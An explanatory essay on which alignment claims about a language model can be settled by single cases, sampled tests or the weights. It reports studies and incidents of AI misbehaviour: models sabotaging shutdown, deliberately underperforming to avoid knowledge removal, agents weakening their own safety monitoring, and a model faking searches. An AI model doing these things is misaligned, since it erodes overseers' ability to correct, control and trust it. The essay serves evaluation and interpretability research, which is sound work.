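# Which alignment questions can only be answered by claims about a model as a whole

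## Claims about one input, about a population of inputs, and about the weights

AI alignment is the effort to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend, and much of the work consists of asking questions about a particular model. A log of a conversation can show whether the model misled someone in it. One log could also show that a certain phrase makes the model mislead people. But the claim that no such phrase exists is about every conversation the model could ever have, and no log contains all of those.

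### A model as a function

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the model is a fixed mathematical function.

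Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with this function, which they write p_θ, where θ is the weights. Its input is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing everything the model reads, from the developer's standing instructions to the user's latest message. Its output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Separate software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Harding and Sharadin treat that software as a background condition, not as part of the model. The function is therefore deterministic, but the random draw usually makes the text vary, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

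A model is also only part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and other components. Such systems often include filters that block harmful text. A filter changes what users see without changing the weights, so testing the product may reveal little about the model inside it.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, between the input and the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input as a(0) = x, each later layer as a(l) = f_θ(a(l−1)), with a different f for each layer, and the output as the last a(l). The weights stay the same for every input but the activations change, which matters a good deal when researchers state what they have learned from activations.

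An input distribution gives the probabilities with which different inputs reach the model, in a test or in use. Let M(y) equal 1 if an output y shows some bad behaviour and 0 if it does not. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses such a pair, a distribution D of prompts and an indicator M, to fix what misbehaviour means in each of its experiments. The rate of bad behaviour is then

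p = Pr[M(y) = 1], for inputs x drawn from D.

This rate depends on both the weights and D. A customer-service model that goes wrong only in Welsh has a rate near zero in Texas and a much higher one in north-west Wales.

### Three kinds of claim, and the evidence for them

A single-input claim is about what a model did on one input, or why. A population-level claim is about how often a model does something across a set or distribution of inputs, or whether it ever does. The truth of a weight-level claim, or the support for it, depends on the model's learned parameters and not only on observed outputs. An example is the claim that the weights still hold knowledge the developer tried to remove.

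Interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, has an older and coarser division. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) separates local explanations, which explain a single output, from global explanations, which explain the model as a whole, and notes that global explanations generally require access to the weights. But "the model as a whole" can mean its behaviour over all inputs or the contents of its parameters, and someone may know a lot about one and very little about the other.

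The three kinds of claim can overlap, because what a claim is about is separate from what supports it. "This model never reveals passwords" is about a population of inputs. Someone might support it with a million test conversations or with a proof from the weights, and the proof would make it a claim about the weights as well. The mismatch to watch for is a claim of one kind supported by evidence of another.

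Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a layer's activations) predicts well whether the model will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If they overwrite the activations and the refusals change, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that the effect will hold for novel jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). If they take one successful jailbreak and work out which change to the activations would have produced a refusal, they have learned something about that one run. All of this evidence comes from inside the model, but none of it supports a claim about every input, because activations belong to particular inputs and the researchers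 looked at only some of them.

A single output can also settle a question about the weights. If a model recites a text that its developer tried to erase from it, and the text was nowhere in the prompt, then the weights still store the text.

### "There is an input" and "for every input"

"The model sometimes misbehaves" means that M = 1 for at least one input x in the set X of possible inputs. "The model never misbehaves" means that M = 0 for every x in X. Each statement is the negation of the other, so a witness, which is one concrete input and output that proves that a behaviour exists, proves "sometimes" and refutes "never". A thousand harmless outputs show that the model was harmless on those thousand occasions, but this does not prove "never" as long as X contains untested inputs.

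Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for.

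The maxim has exceptions, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's line, lists some. The plainest is a set of inputs small enough to exhaust. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit integers, so anyone can check a calculator's addition on all of them. (For a language model even this is less simple, since a user can word the same sum in endless ways.)

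A toy program shows how much depends on the kind of evidence. It accepts any string of eight lowercase letters and answers safely unless the string is one particular one:

```
def answer(s):
    if s == "qzvhtmwk":
        return UNSAFE_REPLY
    return SAFE_REPLY
```

There are 26^8 possible strings, about 2.1 × 10^11. A tester who tries a million at random has about a 5 in a million chance of finding the bad one. The tester will almost certainly report a million passes, and the report will be accurate. Someone who reads the code will find the bad string at once.

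Reading the code turns up the witness and also shows that every string except one takes the same path through the program. Two tests, one on the special string and one on any other, therefore establish what the program does on all 2.1 × 10^11 strings. Dijkstra recommended the same approach in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, which was to study the inside of the mechanism until you can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. He wrote in the *Notes* that when a mechanism is too large to test exhaustively, "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box."

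Brute force would work on the toy program, taking about 58 hours at a million strings a second. It will not work on a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^40 possible inputs of eight tokens, and real inputs can run to many thousands of tokens. Even a proof establishes only that a program conforms to a specification, as the essay on Dijkstra's maxim points out. "Does not mislead the user" is hard to specify, unlike "returns SAFE_REPLY".

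People also can't read a network's weights the way they can read those four lines. A person wrote the program's condition in one place, in a language made for people to read. A training algorithm produced the network's weights, and it need not keep a rule in one place or label it. A rule may be spread over many weights, and one weight may help process many unrelated inputs. The size of the network makes reading it even harder. Singh and colleagues, writing when models had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, judged it infeasible for a human to inspect the units. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers did not understand how their own AI creations worked. The weights contain all the information, and anyone who has them can compute the model's scores for any input, but this covers only one input at a time, as testing does.

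### Four questions about a model

Developers would like to rule out backdoors, hidden goals, deceptive dispositions and dangerous capabilities. Ruling out any of these requires much the same kind of claim, one that covers every input of some kind, including inputs that nobody has sent. The evidence needed to show that one of them is present varies more, and a single example is not always enough.

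A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, phrase or condition. The toy program has one. So does a harmless example in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model that switches to French when its input meets a hidden rule. Saying that a model has a backdoor means claiming that some trigger makes it show the behaviour, and that it doesn't show the behaviour on similar inputs without the trigger. Two prompts that differ only in the trigger come close to being a witness, but it takes more pairs to show that the trigger makes the difference. Saying that a model has no backdoor means claiming that no word, phrase or condition acts as a trigger.

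A hidden goal is an aim that steers a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. To say that a model has one is to claim that a single undisclosed aim causes what it does on many different inputs. One bad output cannot prove this, because confusion might have produced the same output. The claim that a model has no hidden goal is stronger than the claim that it behaves well, since behaving well may for the moment be the best way to pursue such a goal.

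A deceptive disposition is a tendency to mislead under certain conditions, which may not have arisen yet. A model can have one without ever having misled anyone, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. A model lacks this disposition only if it would not mislead under any conditions in the range at issue. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) models alignment as something that fixes behaviour across all possible histories of interaction, of which any test observes a finite set. It proves that, under stated assumptions, behavioural tests alone cannot identify alignment.

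Capability is the odd one out, because even the yes is about a population. On Harding and Sharadin's account a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", the quotation marks being theirs. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formula in the same spirit. Take a distribution Q of questions, a distribution P of prompts and a score m. The capability is present if

E[m(model; q, p)] ≥ τ, for q drawn from Q and p from P,

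where the average has to stay significantly above the baseline τ and survive small changes of wording. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question is therefore no proof of anything. A working program of a thousand lines is much better evidence, as luck hardly explains it. Failures need the same care: *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer can cause one.

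A claim that a model lacks a capability also has to cover every reasonable attempt at elicitation, meaning prompting, tooling or training that aims to bring out the model's best performance. Evaluators have to decide how much training to allow, because a model that cannot do a task as it stands may be able to do it after an afternoon of further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (altering the activations) can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training.

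### Model organisms, and black-box and white-box access

To test a method for detecting flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) builds five from the open model Qwen3-8B, each with one flaw that appears only when the model's standing instructions suggest low oversight. One stops after roughly 25 to 60% of a list of tasks, and another argues against shutting AI systems down. Each has a matched control, trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers throughout. Without the controls, a useless method that flags every model would appear to succeed, because it would flag all five flawed ones.

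*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further, by two methods, to resist confessing. They also confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

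A model organism is known for certain to have one flaw, the one its makers implanted. A control lacks that flaw, but nobody has shown that it lacks every other, so we can't be certain that it has no flaws. Flaws that arise by accident may also be easier or harder to find than implanted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods because the method itself can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit.

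Investigators also differ in what they can access. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers its weights and activations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes this distinction and adds "outside-the-box" access to things like code, documentation and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes a grey-box level between the two, with limited access to internal states and permission to fine-tune the model.

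The scores for the next token are a borderline case. They are the model's output by Harding and Sharadin's definition, but a chat window hides them, and the paper on external access places them in the grey-box level. An evaluator who has these scores can calculate the probability of a given reply, while one who sees only text must estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often that reply appears. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations, so most outside evaluators' findings rest on samples of outputs, whichever kind of claim they make.

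## What a single observed case can settle

Suppose a log shows an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a command line) deleting a customer's files. If the log is genuine, it settles whether the agent deleted them. It often doesn't settle why the agent did so, even though that question is about the same input.

### One act, several causes

The same command would appear in the log under any of several explanations. The agent may have misread its instructions, or lost track of them in a long session. It may have taken the situation for an exercise and played the role it seemed to call for. It may have continued its task when it should have stopped, which OpenAI calls over-persistence. Or it may have had an aim of its own that the files obstructed.

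UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar example of an agent deleting important material, and notes that conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding could explain it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects incidents from real use and instructs its automated classifier to assume a mundane error when the cause is unclear. According to the paper, the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred, but innocent explanations for some acts will probably become less plausible as models get better at complex tasks.

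According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. The company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

### The shutdown case

The safety group Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism after learning that a shutdown would interrupt their task. This looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates whether it was, using Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment.

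The user tells the model to run a command repeatedly. Each run returns a maths problem, and the model has to submit all its answers once the problems are finished. The third run also returns a notice that the next run will shut the machine down, which would stop the model from submitting its answers. The team counted an episode as compliant only if the model ran the command again immediately, so even a harmless look around the file system counted as a failure. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure. The team then varied the set-up and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

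| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus the news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

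OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each.

Gerson and Aditya's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* lists three initially plausible explanations: self-preservation, ambiguous instructions, and a learned tendency to complete tasks regardless of the consequences. Behavior caused by a strong drive to survive should persist despite clear instructions and be most pronounced when the model learns that it will be wiped. Behavior caused by a compulsion to finish tasks should also persist despite clear instructions, but stop once the task is done. If ambiguity was the cause, clear instructions should be enough to stop the behavior, and the behavior did stop when the instructions were made clear.

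The team got the idea from Gemini's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts. In every failure after an advance warning, Gemini had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, and 33% of those without a warning, the text also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. So something like role-play may have contributed, since a model can also learn from a plain statement of priorities what the "puzzle" requires.

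There are other reasons for caution about the 100%. The clarified prompt changed two things at once. It set the priority, and it told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind confirmed this when it tried them. The team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could still exist, and that resistance might return in a modified environment, but argues that behaviour this sensitive to wording is poor evidence of a survival drive.

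A reader objected beneath the post that this missed the point. The reader argued that the model had worked out that being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal, which is true of almost any goal, and that an explicit instruction had merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful way of reaching a goal. One of the investigators replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to resist it, and that the first was enough to explain the results. So the two agree about what happened in these episodes but disagree about what the model would do in others.

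Explaining what happened in any one episode took thousands of others. "The ambiguity caused this" means that the model would have acted differently had the instructions been clear, and nobody can determine that from the original transcript.

### When there is no single cause

The shutdown case was fairly easy because one change to the prompt made the behaviour disappear. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a follow-up by Aditya and Gerson that two Google DeepMind researchers advised, describes a similar case. Aditya and Gerson gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would have knowledge removed instead of being released. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. R1's chain of thought showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. After edits meant to clear this up, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for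 o3.

Their funding-email case was messier. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and it found a file revealing that the company's main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other reasons for disclosure. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but made a small one once they had removed other reasons. Someone who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

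Edits to a prompt can also mislead, because it is hard to know what an edit has changed from the model's point of view. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that an edit rarely worked as intended the first time. There is also no known correct answer to check a conclusion against, so *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of investigation, relies on independent experiments that reach the same conclusion. It tried to show that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, did not believe it was defying the user when it took shortcuts. Confounding factors limited confidence in that conclusion, so it was hard to establish the absence of even one belief in one setting.

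### Incriminating an act and exonerating a model

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team proposed making such investigations a goal of interpretability research, with the aim of "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". When a model does something alarming, researchers should gather enough evidence to decide between specific explanations of that act, instead of trying to prove that the model is aligned.

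One reason is that the right response depends on the cause. A developer who has caught a model scheming needs to raise the alarm, with evidence strong enough to persuade people who would prefer not to act. If the model was confused, the alarm would be a mistake, though the developer should still fix the problem. The other reason is that the team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. Some gaps can be tolerable when explaining one act, but not when proving that something exists nowhere in the network.

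As the team acknowledges in a footnote, the proposal does not help with a model that seems aligned but may be deceiving everyone. The method starts from a suspicious act, and a model waiting for its opportunity may not have committed one. Investigating a hundred acts and finding them all innocent also doesn't establish what the model will do next. The post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* objects that a more ambitious kind of interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and asks what the modest kind offers instead.

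Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding the mechanism helps most when outside behaviour cannot separate the hypotheses, as with scheming. But one reply to Gao points out that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. I think the modest proposal is right about what investigators can do at present, but I agree with the objection that this will not support a claim of safety.

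### Tracing one computation

The shutdown investigation used only black-box methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the same team, explains that white-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that size, and that the investigators stopped when simple methods worked. Researchers can also try to trace the computation that produced an output, and attribution graphs are one of the most developed ways to do this.

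Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons, processes the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the MLPs hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a substitute for them. Its units are features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. If h_ℓ is what the substitute reads at layer ℓ, the features z_ℓ and the imitation ŷ_ℓ of the MLP's output are

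z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) z_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

where E and D are learned matrices and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training pushes ŷ_ℓ towards the real output and penalises active features, so that few are active at once. In the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, an average of 88 were active per token.

When this substitute replaced all of the small model's MLPs, the resulting network's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

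To study a particular prompt, the researchers repair the substitute for that prompt. They copy the attention patterns and layer-normalisation scaling factors from the original model's run, hold them fixed, and add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original. The repaired network gives exactly the original's output, but the error terms force this match, so it is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

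They then draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to node t has the strength

A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

where z_s is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection under the fixed attention. The total input to a feature is the sum of its arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm discards the least influential parts. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained.

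The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. One feature on the last-digit path responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two paths combine to give 95.

The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Across many such tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

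The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the right date for the end of the Second World War from a list, the graph shows that it chose the option marked as correct but not how it knew which one that was, because the method holds attention fixed and so leaves out that step. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source. This is a problem for safety work, where strange inputs matter a good deal.

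Long chains of thought are another difficulty. An attribution graph explains one token, and the token that gives a final answer may be copied from earlier text. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can take around 100 sequential steps to produce one token, but around 100,000 over a thousand-token chain of thought. A graph of the last token in a shutdown episode might leave out most of what led to the decision.

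### Why the graph does not carry over

Even an entirely correct graph for one prompt is a claim about only that input, although making it requires the weights. The arrows depend on how active each feature was and on where attention pointed, and both change with the prompt. The graph leaves out inactive features because their arrows have strength zero. If a backdoor's trigger is absent, the features that would detect it may all be inactive, so even a perfect graph of that run would leave them out. In this respect, the graph shows less than stepping through the toy program on a harmless string, where the reader at least sees the comparison with "qzvhtmwk" fail.

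The labels may not carry over either. On "36+59=", a feature for "6 plus 9" and a feature for "any sum ending in 5" would both be active, and the graph could look the same whichever label was right. On "37+58=", only the second feature would be active. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features in this way when they relied on examples of text. They could correct the labels because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but there is no such complete list for refusals or deception.

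The researchers also tried to read connections that do not depend on a prompt. Part of the connection between two features is the same for every input, and in principle a list of these parts would describe the substitute network in general. But many of the largest connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To filter these out, the researchers weighted each connection by how strongly its two features were active together across a sample of text. This made the connections more readable, but it also made them depend on particular inputs again, because a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears gets a weight of zero if the trigger is not in the sample.

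## Bounding failure rates from a sample of inputs

Even a full explanation of one episode doesn't show how often the model behaves that way. To find out, testers send the model many inputs, grade the outputs and count the failures. The count is often zero, which doesn't prove that the model never fails but does put an upper bound on the failure rate p.

### The ceiling after a clean run

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the input distribution D and takes one output for each. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

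(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. For a model that handles a million queries a day, a rate below that bound could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day.

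| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 1 |

If a sample of n inputs contains one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it rises to about 6.3/n. These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the failure rate at which so few failures would occur only 5% of the time. The method can also give a lower bound, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is usually zero when failures are rare. A sample with no failures therefore cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the upper bound.

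The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly clear a model whose failure rate is at the ceiling one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular model is below the ceiling, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Kaur calculates how far a result should shift such beliefs. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through all of them without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time, so a run with no failures is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time, so the same result is weak evidence about failures that rare.

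One failure in 520 inputs proves that the model can fail, but it is also evidence for a failure rate below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520.

### Negative claims as hypothesis tests

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply the same reasoning to claims that a model cannot do something. A policy sets a threshold p₀, and evaluators run n independent trials, of which the model succeeds at the dangerous task in k. They start from the assumption that the true success rate is at least p₀. In the standard exact test, they reject this assumption only if

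Pr[k or fewer successes in n trials, when p = p₀] ≤ 0.05.

With k = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure bound. The test is one-sided because evaluators only want to know whether the rate is below the threshold.

Such a test can also fail to clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves for their tests, which show the chance of clearing a model at each possible true rate. With a threshold of 0.1% and a rule that allows no successes in 2,995 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.05% passes only 22% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, passes 74% of the time. Allowing one success in about 4,740 trials raises that model's chance of passing to 92%.

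Evaluators can also decide during testing when to stop. In a sequential probability ratio test, they choose a low rate p₁ and, after each trial, update the ratio of the likelihood of the results so far at p₁ to their likelihood at p₀. The ratio rises slightly when the model fails at the dangerous task and falls a lot when it succeeds. They stop when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. However, at a 0.1% threshold, no valid procedure can clear a model in fewer than 2,995 trials, even if the model fails every time, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce such a record more than 5% of the time. Any saving is therefore relative to larger tests that tolerate a few successes.

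Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities at their thresholds, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of making this error. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the clean trials needed for each capability from about 3,000 to about 5,300. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and one based on Simes' method. They applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

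### What has to be true of the tests

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, and that the grader recognises a failure.

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction, and also warns that 100 messages from an expert attacker, each adapted to the last reply, count as one trial.

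Sending the same prompt repeatedly can reveal harmful answers that a single try misses, but it does not make up for a lack of different prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

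Reports should state which of these rates they give. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many were harmful, so nobody can work out the rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

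Making the tests match real use is harder, and running more tests can't make up for a mismatch. Kaur imagines a model that fails only on inputs in some region A. If A makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use, the model will pass nearly every test and still fail most of the time in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of those to compare them with.

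Developers with access to real conversations can estimate failure rates better. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

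Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than to changes in what users asked. So matching the users' messages is not enough to predict failure rates accurately when the model's input also includes what its tools return.

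A product may also receive inputs from several distributions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that when m settings have nothing in common, estimating the failure rate in all of them to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² tests, which is hardly better than testing each separately. If the settings overlap, testers can draw one shared sample and reweight it for each setting. If a customer-service model fails only in Welsh, tests in English won't reveal the failure.

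Use can also change after the test. People find new uses for a model, and attackers look for inputs that make it fail and share them. The test also doesn't match real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if the inputs are otherwise realistic.

If the grader catches only half of the failures and misses the others at random, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles. But if it always misses a particular kind of failure, the test gives no ceiling for that kind. Angell and colleagues warn that the language models they use as judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection. False alarms also matter when the target failure rate is one in a million. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million tests, all of which somebody has to check.

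### Forecasting the worst query

A clean run doesn't show how narrowly the model passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information to make predictions about deployments much larger than the test. Instead of recording a pass or a fail for each query x, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that an output y sampled for that query shows the bad behaviour:

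p_elicit(x) = Pr[M(y) = 1], for y drawn from the model's outputs on x.

The failure rate p is the average elicitation probability over all queries in D. Jones and colleagues are more interested in the highest elicitation probabilities, which often account for much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the value that one query in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough estimate of Q(1,000). But a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one with an elicitation probability near Q(100,000), which the test is too small to estimate directly.

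To get there, they convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p_elicit),

which rises with the probability and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores belong to the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores its logarithm falls along a straight line:

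log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S = 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting this back to a probability gives the forecast of Q(n).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduces the exponent's magnitude by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the magnitude falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 is therefore forecast to get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78), although no query in the test came close to that rate.

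Many low probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one bad output from n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one query's elicitation probability. For 100,000 queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each, this chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by combining the measured probabilities with those from the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts are

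For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the results against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

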